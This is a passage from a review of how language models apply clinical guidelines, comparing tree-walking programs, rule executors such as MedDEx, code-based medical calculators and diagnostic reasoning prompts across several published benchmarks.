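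Two physicians who co-wrote the paper then rated seven answers from each of the better combinations of model and method. They scored the answers for incorrect content, omissions and possible harm on a scale from 0 to 2 (best). GPT-4's answers averaged 1.10 with the tree and 2.00 with if-else, the reverse of their order in the automatic test. The tree scored higher for the other two models, by 1.86 to 1.24 for GPT-3.5 and by 2.00 to 1.43 for PaLM 2.

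The paper doesn't explain GPT-4's low rating. The physicians rated answers from a separate run, and with seven answers, a few bad ones can change the average a lot. GPT-4's 1.14 for incorrect content, for example, could come from four flawless answers and three very poor ones. A tree walk also produces text at every node, so the physicians may have had more to object to even when the final treatment was right. These ratings don't support strong conclusions in either direction.

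### CPGPrompt: safe referrals, wrong pathways

Deng and colleagues tested CPGPrompt on 323 synthetic patient notes, running GPT-4o on the full set five times. They scored two decisions: whether to refer the patient, and which of the guideline's specific actions to take. The table also includes the F1 of a system that refers every patient, a comparison the paper doesn't make.

| Guideline | Notes that call for referral | Referral F1 | Referral F1 if everyone is referred | Possible actions | F1 for the specific action |
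|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 98 of 128 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 24 | 0.44 |
| Lower back pain | 99 of 99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 | 0.72 |
| Prostate cancer | 91 of 96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 11 | 0.77 |

CPGPrompt missed no referrals under any of the three guidelines (a recall of 1.00), which Deng and colleagues present as an important safety feature. But the test made this easy. All 99 back-pain notes count as referrals, even though the guideline's actions include simple painkillers and monitoring, so perfect recall there doesn't show that the program can tell which patients need a referral. The instructions for writing the simplest headache notes also required each note to state the diagnosis, so when the program asked whether the patient had a thunderclap headache, the answer was already in the note.

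For headache, the precision of 0.82 implies that CPGPrompt referred 21 or 22 of the 30 patients who didn't need a referral, which is barely better than referring everyone. The prostate result is more encouraging because the system correctly referred none of the five patients who didn't need it, but five is a very small sample.

The January 2026 preprint, later published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, gives two sets of figures for headache. The abstract gives 0.85 for the lowest referral F1 and 0.47 for the F1 on the specific action, while the results section and its table give 0.90 and 0.44. An F1 of 0.85 is impossible with perfect recall on these notes, because even referring everyone would score 0.87. The 0.90 matches the precision and recall in the table. The figures for the specific action cannot be checked this way, but 0.44 is safer because it appears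 in both the table and the text that discusses it.

Negation caused much of the system's difficulty with headaches. Notes often say that a patient "denies neurological deficits" or has no warning signs, and the system tended to refer these patients anyway. The F1 for the specific action was 0.30 on notes that describe one condition while ruling out another, and 0.06 on notes with no qualifying condition. This score gives equal weight to every action, so wrong answers spread across different actions can lower it sharply, and 0.06 doesn't mean that 6% of the answers were right. Negation caused fewer problems in the prostate guideline, where most questions concern a number, such as whether a blood marker is at least 20 micrograms per litre.

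The model had a different weakness on the back-pain guideline, where it sometimes couldn't combine phrases about time and match them to the right branch. For example, the guideline separates a first episode that began within the last 12 weeks from pain in the same period that has failed to improve after one to six weeks.

CPGPrompt also tended to stop earlier than the correct path would, as expected from false "yes" answers near the top of the tree. Deng and colleagues consider this caution useful because the urgent questions come first. They also acknowledge its drawbacks, including busier emergency departments, longer waits and unnecessary tests.

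They also suggest that longer notes add noise, but their figures don't support this. In a separate test on back pain, the F1 was 0.84 for notes of up to 100 words, 0.76 for medium-length notes and 0.82 for notes over 200 words.

The study has no baseline, chain-of-thought or otherwise. GPT-4o might have chosen actions more accurately, or less, if it had received the same guideline in one prompt and reasoned freely. CPGPrompt's results show where a tree walk fails but not whether another method would fail less often.

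### The whole tree in the prompt

An alternative is to let the model read the whole tree and work out the path itself. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 55 decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres. Language models wrote a patient description for each path through a tree, and the model being tested had to choose what to do next from the endpoints of the same tree. After quality filtering, 7,747 questions remained.

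The researchers first tested 25 models without the trees, then gave 17 of them the relevant tree in JSON format. The prompt didn't specify how to walk the tree, so this test comes closer than the COVID-19 study to measuring the effect of rule content alone.

| Model | Accuracy without the tree | Accuracy with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 60.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 56.5% | 76.9% |
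| Meditron-70B (medical) | 25.3% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| MedAlpaca-7B (medical) | 41.2% | 40.7% |

Thirteen of the 17 models gained between 11 and 24 percentage points. Of the other four, Llama 3.2-1B gained 4 points and the two MedAlpaca models moved by 2 points or less. These three are small or old and may be unable to use a tree in this format. The fourth was DeepSeek-V3, whose result is harder to explain because it is a strong model and much weaker ones improved a great deal. A technical fault is possible, but the paper doesn't discuss the result.

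Training the models on the trees, instead of showing them the right tree with each question, made little difference for most models tested. This suggests that a hospital would do better to supply the guideline with each case than to rely on a model having learned it.

Even o4-mini got more than a fifth of the questions wrong when given the tree. Some of these errors may come from faults in the questions. Two sample questions printed in the paper nearly give away their answers. The first describes a plan to start six cycles of arsenic trioxide, then asks which treatment comes next, and the correct answer is arsenic trioxide. The second asks whether to consider whole-lung irradiation, and the correct option is to consider it. Without the tree, GPT-4.1 still got the second question wrong, choosing chemotherapy with palliative surgery. With the tree, it chose correctly and gave an explanation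 that followed the branches.

Li and colleagues didn't use a program to walk the trees one question at a time, so their results can't show how many of the remaining errors that would have prevented.

### Reading the guideline or walking it

*Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* comes closer to answering that question because it tests both ways of giving the guideline to the same model. The study used 347 published cases of kidney cysts, masses near the ovary and thyroid nodules. In one condition, GPT-4o received passages retrieved from the guideline and reasoned over them with CoT prompting. In another, a program led it through a graph of the same guideline one local question at a time, also with CoT prompting.

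| GPT-4o with CoT | Kidney cysts | Masses near the ovary | Thyroid nodules | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 52.8% | 57.3% | 44.7% | 51.9% |
| Retrieved guideline text | 86.6% | 84.6% | 67.0% | 80.1% |
| Program walks the graph | 89.0% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

Supplying the text added 28 points, and walking the graph added less than 3 more. The second gain amounts to nine more correct cases out of 347, which could be due to chance. The walk did better on thyroid nodules and worse on masses near the ovary. The researchers point out that a thyroid nodule's risk category depends on several features together, and a fixed sequence of questions may help most in such cases. But retrieval can also miss a relevant passage, so some of the thyroid gain may come from content that the retrieved text lacked. The walk was also slower, taking 17 to 35 seconds per case compared with 6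 or 7.

The best result came from Jev, a model released in September 2026 that scores a list of possible answers without generating text. Its accuracy was 57.3% with only the case and the answer options, and 90.8% with the graph, in under two seconds per case. The study didn't test Jev with retrieved text, so again we can't tell how much of the gain came from the guideline's content and how much from following it step by step. But Jev beat GPT-4o on the same graph, so a model evidently doesn't have to write out its reasoning at each node to follow a guideline well.

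Some of the remaining errors were false "yes" answers in 11 thyroid cases, where the model treated "ill-defined margins" or "irregular shape" as "irregular margins", a separate feature that leads to a higher-risk branch. The definitions attached to the questions didn't contrast these terms. The fault is in the written rule, so a single correction could fix it for all future patients.

### Stronger models and harder guidelines

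GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on single questions, but they still have trouble with whole guidelines. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models by giving them the full text of a guideline and a synthetic case that the guideline could settle. Over 7,458 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision 75.4% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.1% and GPT-5.4 63.1%. GPT-5.2 drew up the reference pathways and wrote the cases, so some answers marked wrong may reflect its mistakes, although checks on a sample found problems in fewer than 1% of cases.

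One Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was equally accurate (63.0%) with and without built-in reasoning, and the written steps of the version with reasoning matched the guideline's pathway less closely.

Accuracy fell by an average of 40.5 points, to 45.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23.7% for GPT-5.4, when the models had to collect the facts themselves by asking a simulated patient one question per turn. Part of the drop occurred because GPT-5.4 completed only about three quarters of its conversations in the required format. The models also chose their questions badly. Even in a case that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right, it left out some of the guideline's questions, added others and asked some in the wrong order.

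The order in which a model asks questions can affect its answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built tasks from diagnostic trees in which an early finding determines which later ones matter. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they gathered every fact they needed. Harder cases may account for some of this, because a model is likely to both ask and answer badly on them. Across the study's wider set of tasks, which included mathematics and logic, models often stopped asking before they had enough information.

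A program that holds the tree makes these choices instead of the model, so tree-walking may help more in a conversation with a patient than on a finished note, which already contains all the facts. Chen and colleagues didn't include a program-led interview, which would have tested this directly.

Someone still has to choose the right tree. In CPGPrompt, the researchers started every headache patient at the top of the headache tree. In MedGUIDE, a small classifier picked the right tree for 98% of the descriptions, but language models had written those descriptions from the trees. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, suggest that the choice can be much harder. They tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 1,586 decisions drawn from NCCN guidelines. For 35.7% of the decisions, no model was right, and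 the failures were concentrated where a model had to choose between pathways before reasoning within one. With liver cancer, for instance, it had to decide whether a patient belonged on the branch for surgery, transplant or drug treatment.

The same benchmark includes cases where a treatment decision should wait for missing information. If a patient has advanced bowel cancer and the record doesn't mention the tumour's RAS gene, the right step is to order a RAS test before considering certain drugs. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other seven models, without scoring higher overall. A strict yes-or-no tree could lead any model to make this mistake, because "no" would have to cover both a negative test and a missing one. A third answer, like MedDM's, would let the program stop and request the test.

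## Letting program code apply the rule

When a program steps through a guideline tree, the model still has to judge every condition. Lu and colleagues give the model less to do in MedDEx (Medical Decision Execution), their October 2026 system, by having a rule executor choose the guideline branch.

### How MedDEx divides the work

For a patient with lung cancer, MedDEx works in three steps:

1. The model reads the record and fills in typed values, meaning that each fact has a fixed set of permitted answers. They cover the type of tumour, its mutations, any surgery or earlier treatment, and how far the cancer has spread. Some facts, such as mutation status, can be "unknown".
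2. The rule executor works out the stage of the cancer and then tests the guideline's conditions in order until one of them selects a treatment scenario.
3. The model receives the record, the facts and the guideline text for that scenario, and writes the plan.

The TNM stage has three parts: the tumour's size and local spread (T), the lymph nodes it has reached (N), and distant spread (M). The model only extracts the evidence. The code then sets T from the tumour's size and raises it if, for example, the tumour has invaded the chest wall. It takes N from the furthest group of lymph nodes with confirmed cancer and ignores uncertain or benign findings when it sets M.

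The code then goes down this list and stops at the first condition that holds. A driver mutation is one that helps the cancer grow and that a drug may be able to target.

| Order | Condition | Treatment scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant spread, driver mutation, cancer progressed after earlier treatment | Later treatment, with driver mutation |
| 2 | Distant spread, driver mutation | First treatment, with driver mutation |
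| 3 | Distant spread limited to five lesions, no earlier treatment | Limited spread |
| 4 | Distant spread, cancer progressed after earlier treatment | Later treatment, no driver mutation |
| 5 | Any other distant spread | First treatment, no driver mutation |
| 6 | No distant spread, tumour already removed | Treatment after surgery |
| 7 | No distant spread, N3 | Locally advanced, inoperable |
| 8 | No distant spread, N2 or T3 or T4 | Possibly operable |
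| 9 | Anything else | Operable |

A patient with a driver mutation, three distant lesions and no earlier treatment meets conditions 2, 3 and 5, and the code always chooses condition 2 because it comes first of the three.

Two AI coding assistants, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the executor's code. The researchers checked it against the guidelines, ran example tests and froze it before the evaluation. They acknowledge that no independent clinicians validated it.

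### One lung cancer patient

Surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, from one patient in the study. One of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer, and the tumour had a driver mutation in the EGFR gene. The treating clinician recorded the stage as T1bN1M0 and chose osimertinib, a drug that targets EGFR, for at least three years.

MedDEx extracted these facts and computed the same stage. There was no distant spread and the tumour had been removed, so condition 6 selected treatment after surgery. The model then recommended osimertinib for at least three years, as the clinician had.

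Two other systems made errors at different steps. MedAgents, in which several copies of a model discuss a case as specialists, did not choose a treatment setting and suggested chemotherapy or any EGFR-type drug. LCAgent, which also uses code to choose the scenario, missed the positive lymph node but still recommended osimertinib.

MedDEx records each step, so a reviewer can trace a bad plan to an error in the extracted facts, the stage, the scenario or the final text. A staging error doesn't always lead to the wrong scenario. In this case, MedDEx would have chosen the right one even if it had missed the positive node, because condition 6 doesn't use N.

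### Can a better prompt replace the code?

Lu and colleagues, whose overall results appear in the first section, tested this question on LungCURE, a set of 1,000 real lung cancer cases that come with the treating clinicians' plans. They supplied the correct stage and identical patient facts, so only the choice of scenario could differ. In the table, "exact" means the same scenario as the clinician's plan, and "group" means the same broader group of scenarios.

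| Who chooses the scenario | Exact | Group | Exact, no distant spread | Exact, distant spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| The same, plus the entry rules | 59.5% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| The same, plus CoT | 58.3% | 94.2% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| The same, plus nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| The same, plus a vote over five answers | 36.1% | 93.3% | 58.2% | 12.5% |
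| Rule executor | 79.9% | 94.2% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

CoT raised agreement on the group by 19 points, matching the executor, though it showed no apparent benefit in the first column. With CoT, the model nearly always reached the right part of the guideline but often picked the wrong scenario within it. The paper doesn't list the groups, but first and later treatment of the same kind of disease would be easy to confuse.

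The executor's lead also comes mostly from patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs. They make up a little under half of the cases but account for about nine tenths of the overall lead of 20 points. The executor was almost 38 points better than the model with the entry rules on these patients, but only about 4 points better on the rest.

The overlapping conditions may explain this. A patient with distant spread can fit several scenarios, and only the order of the rules determines which one applies. A model that selects the scenario that best describes the patient might choose "limited spread" where the code chooses "driver mutation", and its choice could sound sensible. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report which scenarios the model confused.

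The collapse with worked examples is odd, because the executor supplied the answers in those examples. A worked example helped on the Chinese quality indicators, though. Small models may perform poorly with nine long examples in one prompt, so the result is weak evidence against examples in general. The model scored even lower, 12.0%, when it had to answer in a fixed format without CoT.

As the paper describes them, none of the prompts told the model to test the nine conditions one at a time and stop at the first that holds. The experiment therefore compares code with free reasoning over a written rule, and it can't show how much of the gap between them a rule-following prompt would close.

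### What the executor depends on

The 79.9% depended on having the correct stage. When MedDEx had to work out the stage itself, exact agreement was 67.0%. Lu and colleagues then removed the parts that prepare the executor's inputs, one after another, and left the rules alone:

| Input to the executor | Exact | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Full MedDEx | 67.0% | 78.9% |
| Without the code that computes the stage | 65.3% | 77.9% |
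| Also without a separate request for staging evidence | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| Also without typed values | 24.7% | 59.6% |

In the last row, the executor worked from a free-text profile of the patient and a stage predicted by the model. The code still applied the same rules without error, but its output matched the clinician's scenario for only about a quarter of the patients.

The stage calculator made little difference to the choice of scenario. It raised the share of patients with a fully correct TNM stage from 8.1% to 26.9%, but added less than 2 points to exact agreement. This is because the nine conditions depend on whether there is distant spread, whether N is 2 or 3, and whether T is at least 3, so a stage can be wrong in detail and still lead to the right branch.

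The finished plans show the same pattern. A language model scored how well each plan agreed with the clinician's:

| Patient facts | Model determines the stage | Code determines the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Typed values | 55.9 | 57.6 |

Typed values added about 9 points, and coded staging added about 2. Typed values are similar to the fill-in-the-blank facts that Yu and colleagues used in a single prompt, so a hospital could adopt them without writing any rule code.

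When the model rather than the code chose the scenario, plan agreement fell by only 3.2 points. Giving the model the guideline text for all nine scenarios, instead of just the selected one, lowered agreement by 12.7 points. Much of the executor's value may therefore come from keeping irrelevant text out of the final prompt, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that irrelevant rules reduce the benefit of the relevant one.

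Coded staging improved the explanations. For the same computed stages, a language model gave an average score of 70.8 to explanations that named the rule behind each category and 46.5 to the model's own explanations.

### Whole plans, other benchmarks and cost

With Qwen2.5-7B on the English records, MedDEx raised plan agreement from 45.5 with direct prompting to 57.6. MedDEx also scored higher on a simple comparison of drug names, which needs no language model as judge, with an F1 of 52.8% against 42.3%. Part of the gain may come from the content of the rules, which direct prompting may have lacked. The paper states that all methods received the same guideline knowledge, but it also describes direct prompting as giving the model "the task prompt only". With Qwen3-8B on the Chinese records, MedDEx scored lower than LCAgent, at 53.9 against 57.4.

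On the cancer questions of MedGUIDE, MedDEx hardly helped. Qwen3-8B scored 69.7% with it, 68.8% with a single prompt and 69.4% with MedAgents. Lu and colleagues explain that the rules often permit several options, leaving the model to choose among them. On MEGA-CDP, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the score for reaching the right conclusion rose from 83.2 with a single prompt to 96.3. This is close to a best case because the researchers had compiled the rules from the benchmark's own decision trees, so the code held exactly the rule that defines the right answer.

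MedDEx uses far fewer model calls and much less time than systems in which several models respond to one another. On MedGUIDE it made 2 model calls per case and took 1.1 seconds, compared with 20.7 calls and 152 seconds for MedAgents. But a single prompt took one call and 0.9 seconds and was almost as accurate. On MEGA-CDP, MedDEx was faster than even the single prompt (15 seconds against 50). These figures exclude the work of writing and checking the rules, which the paper doesn't estimate.

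All three models in the study are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Frontier models would probably choose the scenario more reliably from the written rules, so the 20-point gap may not hold for them.

The reference answers are also rough. They come from a program the researchers wrote to infer each patient's scenario from the diagnosis line and treatment keywords in the clinician's plan. The program may infer the wrong scenario from some plans. A clinician may also have had a good reason to depart from the guideline, and code that follows the guideline is then marked wrong. The researchers also wrote the executor, so any interpretation of the scenarios built into both programs would favour the executor.

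### Written arithmetic and calculators

The case for using code is easier to make for medical calculators, such as formulas for kidney function and scores for heart risk, because computer programs are clearly better at arithmetic than language models. In an example from Krohn-Grimberghe, GLM-4.7 had to calculate $0.9938^{53}$, part of a formula for kidney function in a 53-year-old, and wrote 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. The error is under 1%, but several such errors in one calculation can push the result outside the 5% margin that MedCalc-Bench allows.

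Some of the most impressive results for code reflect more than better arithmetic. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turn research abstracts into 2,164 small programs that each compute a published risk score. On 350 exam-style questions, GPT-4 was right 40.9% of the time with CoT prompting and 87.7% of the time when it could choose and run one of these programs. GPT-3.5 improved from 32.1% to 54.6%. But the programs also contained the scoring rules, which the model had to remember under CoT prompting, so the comparison mixes the effect of having the rules with the effect of running code.

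The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports that, in a study by Goodell and colleagues, ready-made calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based systems and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based ones. The calculators also did better than a code interpreter alone, which handles the arithmetic but leaves the model to supply the formula.

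*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring each part. GPT-5.5 wrote one Python program for each of the 55 calculators in the corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, using rules retrieved from sites such as MDCalc, a collection of medical calculators. The system ran each program on eight training cases and returned any failures to GPT-5.5 for up to four rounds of repair. Qwen3-8B then extracted the values from each patient note, and the program calculated the result.

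| Method, with Qwen3-8B reading the notes | Accuracy on 1,100 cases |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 14.0% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 31.6% |
| One worked example | 62.7% |
| Fine-tuned, no code | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuned, with code that GPT-5.5 wrote without retrieved rules or repair | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuned, with code based on retrieved rules and repaired after tests | 86.7% |

Moving the calculation into code added less than 4 points when GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking up the rules or repairing its mistakes. Retrieval and repair together added another 13, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The fine-tuned model had already learned much about the rules from more than 10,000 training cases, so code would probably help an untrained model more. Still, code is of little use if the formula is wrong, and even GPT-5.5, a frontier model in 2026, made many mistakes when it wrote these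 formulas unaided. Given correct inputs, its unaided programs returned the right answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 94.9% for those written with retrieval and repair.

### When the code is wrong

The best version of the system got 146 cases wrong. In 80 of them, the model had misread at least one value in the note. In the other 66, it had extracted everything correctly and the error came from the program, including its rounding or output format.

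One of the 80 involved the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in someone with chest pain. The patient had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol. The note didn't mention high cholesterol, and the model didn't infer it from the drug. The program therefore counted two risk factors instead of three and returned a score of 4 instead of 5. Testing the program would not have caught the mistake, because its arithmetic was correct.

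One of the 66 involved a patient taking the steroid hydrocortisone, and the program had to convert the dose to another steroid. It checked whether the drug's name contained "cortisone" before it checked for "hydrocortisone". Since "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated the drug as cortisone, which is weaker, and returned 4.89 mg instead of about 6.03 mg.

A mistake like this affects every patient who takes the same drug, whereas a model's slip in arithmetic may affect only one. But a programmer who finds the mistake can correct it for everyone by swapping two lines. Eight random test cases were evidently too few to reveal it. Jin and colleagues' programs passed 91.6% of tests with values that GPT-4 had made up, but only 84.0% of tests that people had written to include difficult cases close to a decision threshold.

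Errors in code can also go unnoticed for a long time. Krohn-Grimberghe found that the original MedCalc-Bench program for a widely used index of chronic illness contained the misspelling "liver_diease", so it gave patients with liver disease no points for it. The benchmark then used those scores as correct answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimate that at least 27% of the original test answers were wrong or impossible to compute from the note. Grading by those answers made recent frontier models look 16 to 23 points less accurate than they were. Older scores on this benchmark, including GPT-4's, are best read as rough comparisons between methods.

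Good code and good arithmetic don't solve the problem of missing values. When Jin and colleagues applied 16 calculators to emergency department notes, the HEART score and a rule for neck injuries performed worst because the system made wrong assumptions about facts missing from the notes. The executor in MedDEx has a similar weakness. The model can record a mutation as unknown, but the list of scenarios has no branch for "order the test first", so the code still has to assign the patient to one of the existing branches.

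### Strong models with code

Frontier models can write and run their own code for each patient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that, with access to Python, that model scored 86.2% on the corrected MedCalc-Bench and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2%. Zhong and colleagues obtained almost the same result, 86.7%, from an 8-billion-parameter model with prepared calculators. A hospital that uses a fixed set of clinical scores may therefore not need a frontier model to compute them, although in this case a frontier model wrote the calculators.

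Anthropic reports no score without Python, so the results don't show how much code helps a strong model. Krohn-Grimberghe's estimate for GPT-5.2 Thinking also lacks a score without code. That model had the written formula, web search and code tools, and it solved 140 of the 198 cases that the weaker GLM-4.6V had failed. Its overall accuracy would be 94.7% if it also solved every case that GLM-4.6V got right. Benchmark errors matter at that level, because at least 19 of the 58 remaining failures appeared to be faults in the reference answers or the grading.

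These tests specify which score the model should calculate. Doctors often ask vaguer questions, such as how much danger a patient with chest pain is in. In *MedMCP-Calc*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 118 such tasks, which require a model to query a hospital database, choose the right calculators and work out the results. They tested 23 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even the best had trouble choosing all the calculators a task needed and retrieving the right data. Many also tended to do the arithmetic in writing rather than use the Python tool. In MedDEx, the program runs the rules for every patient, so the model doesn't choose whether to use it.

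## Diagnosis where no written rule settles the answer

A rule executor can choose between nine lung cancer scenarios because someone has listed them and written conditions for each, but doctors making a diagnosis often have no such list. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 58-year-old man who has had on-and-off heaviness in his chest for ten days, usually after climbing stairs. He smokes, and both his parents had heart attacks in their fifties. His ECG shows non-specific changes, and his troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is normal.

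The question of what is wrong with this man has hundreds of possible answers, compared with two for whether a coma score has risen. The severity of his symptoms also matters, since mild breathlessness is weaker evidence than severe breathlessness. Vague symptoms may be one reason why CPGPrompt did worse on headaches than on prostate cancer. His findings also bear on different diagnoses. Pain on exertion suggests angina, which comes from narrowed heart arteries, while a normal troponin makes a heart attack less likely but doesn't rule out narrowed arteries.

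Many individual diseases have written diagnostic criteria, but there is rarely a written rule for choosing among all the diseases a patient might have. Prompts for diagnosis therefore tend to specify how the model should reason without supplying clinical rules.

### Prompts modelled on clinicians' reasoning

In *Diagnostic Reasoning Prompts Reveal the Potential for Large Language Model Interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary CoT prompting with four prompts based on how clinicians reason. They used 518 diagnostic questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and removed the multiple-choice options, so the models had to name the disease themselves.

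Every prompt contained the same two example questions, but the worked reasoning differed between prompts. In one example, a woman becomes breathless and drowsy after hip surgery and has petechiae, tiny spots of bleeding under the skin. She has a fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow blocks small blood vessels.

| Prompt | Worked reasoning for this patient | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
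| Ordinary CoT | Lists the main findings and names the disease | 46% | 76% |
| Differential diagnosis | Lists six possible causes, then uses the petechiae to choose | 38% | 78% |
| Intuitive | Matches the findings to a disease they suggest | 48% | 77% |
| Analytical | Explains how fat from the bone would cause each finding | 40% | 78% |
| Bayesian | Starts from a probability of 0.05% and raises it with each finding | 42% | 72% |

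GPT-3.5 did significantly worse with the differential and analytical prompts than with ordinary CoT. For GPT-4, none of the differences was statistically significant. On about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 scored 38% with ordinary CoT and 34% with the differential prompt, also not a significant difference. While developing the prompts, the researchers noticed that asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better when they did not specify the steps.

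The study supports the limited claim that GPT-4 could imitate clinicians' reasoning without a detectable loss of accuracy. A real loss is still possible, especially with the Bayesian prompt, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.1 points worse to 1.2 points better. Both models tested are now old.

The Bayesian prompt shows how superficial the imitation could be. Bayes' theorem says that

$$\text{odds after a finding} = \text{odds before it} \times \text{likelihood ratio},$$

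where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. In the worked example, petechiae raise the probability of fat embolism from 0.05% to 5%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 105. The altered mental state then raises it to 10% (a ratio of 2.1) and the recent surgery to 60% (13.5). The prompt gives no source for any of these numbers.

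GPT-4 copied this format for a woman with a lung infection and reached the correct diagnosis. In its reasoning, it raised the probability of histoplasmosis, a fungal disease, from 20% to 25% because her mother was taking methotrexate, although it wrote that this didn't directly imply the disease. It raised the probability again because the woman's inhaler hadn't helped, a detail that wasn't in the question.

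Two physicians on the team also read 100 of GPT-4's differential-diagnosis rationales without seeing the questions. They found false statements or faulty logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones. If 78% of the 100 answers were right, as in the full test, about 14 right answers and 14 wrong ones had faulty rationales. A doctor who spotted an error could then conclude only that the answer was about as likely to be right as wrong.

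### Organising the findings before diagnosing

A prompt can also specify how to prepare the facts and leave the diagnosis to free-form reasoning. Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. In the first step, the model sorted each case under headings such as family history, medications and laboratory results, and wrote "No information provided" under any empty heading. In the second, it made a diagnosis with both the original text and this summary available.

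The two-step method was right in 60.6% of cases, compared with 56.5% for an ordinary CoT prompt. It was right in 27 cases that CoT got wrong, but wrong in 14 that CoT got right. The reported p-value is 0.042, but an exact version of the same test gives about 0.06, so chance could explain the difference. There is stronger evidence that the two-step method more often included the correct disease in the model's top three, doing so in 18 cases where CoT didn't and failing in 5 where CoT did.

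In one case, a patient with a recurrent rash suddenly developed neurological symptoms. With CoT, the model diagnosed Behçet's disease. With the two-step method, it rated Behçet's less likely because the patient lacked mouth and genital ulcers, and correctly chose a rarer condition, Sweet's disease of the nervous system. The headings may have helped the model take absent findings into account.

When the model received only its own summary, accuracy fell back to 56.2%, so the summaries probably left out something useful. The first step also told the model it was an experienced radiologist and gave it an extra round of writing before it answered, so the study doesn't show that organising the facts caused the gain.

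*"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o made significantly more correct diagnoses when the prompt said that the case came from a quiz. Quizzes favour unusual diseases, so the source of a case affects which diagnoses are likely even before the findings are considered. Sonoda and colleagues cite an experiment by Fukushima and colleagues in which wrongly describing the setting as primary care lowered accuracy. The same findings can therefore justify different diagnoses in different settings, and criteria that list only findings don't account for this.

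### Supplying the diagnostic criteria

In *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model does receive diagnostic criteria. They selected 511 real notes from an American hospital database, covering 25 disease categories and 65 possible final diagnoses. Nine physicians marked the findings in each note that led to the diagnosis and used criteria from published guidelines to explain why.

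The models worked with four levels of help: no extra knowledge, a list of the possible diagnoses, the diagnostic flow (for example, from suspected stroke to a particular kind of stroke), or the flow with the criteria for each diagnosis. With the flow, a model first chose a disease category, then extracted findings from the note and moved through the flow step by step. The table gives the share of correct final diagnoses.

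| Model | No extra knowledge | List of diagnoses | Flow | Flow and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 36.4% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3-70B | 3.7% | 50.2% | 60.6% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.9% | 22.3% | 45.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4 | 7.4% | 63.6% | 61.0% | 61.1% |

The first column mostly reflects wording, because a model without the list often named a disease differently from the reference. GPT-4 did no better with the flow and criteria than with the list alone. Llama 3-70B gained from both, while the two weaker models gained from the flow but lost a little when the criteria made the prompt longer. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts also differed in other ways, so comparisons between the list and the flow are rough.

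Part of the problem was choosing which criteria to use. GPT-4 picked the wrong disease category for about 19% of the notes, so the criteria it then used were for the wrong disease. When it picked the right category, it reached the right final diagnosis about three quarters of the time.

The criteria had a much larger effect on GPT-4's explanations. For findings that both the model and the physicians had identified, the researchers measured how often the model also gave the same reason and linked the finding to the same diagnosis. This share was 18.6% with the list, 48.1% with the flow and 64.5% with the criteria. Some of this increase was inevitable because the physicians' explanations followed the same criteria. The closer match would still help an auditor, who could compare each step with a guideline, but accuracy did not improve.

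Including written criteria in the prompt didn't help GPT-4 identify more of the physicians' findings. It identified 46% of them with the criteria and 48% with the list. Prompting the model about each criterion in turn might work better than merely including them all.

For 73 of the notes, the record lacked a finding that the criteria required, perhaps because nobody had done the test. The physicians added a plausible finding to these notes for the main experiment, and the researchers then tested three models on both versions:

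| Model | Original note, flow | Original note, flow and criteria | Finding added, flow | Finding added, flow and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
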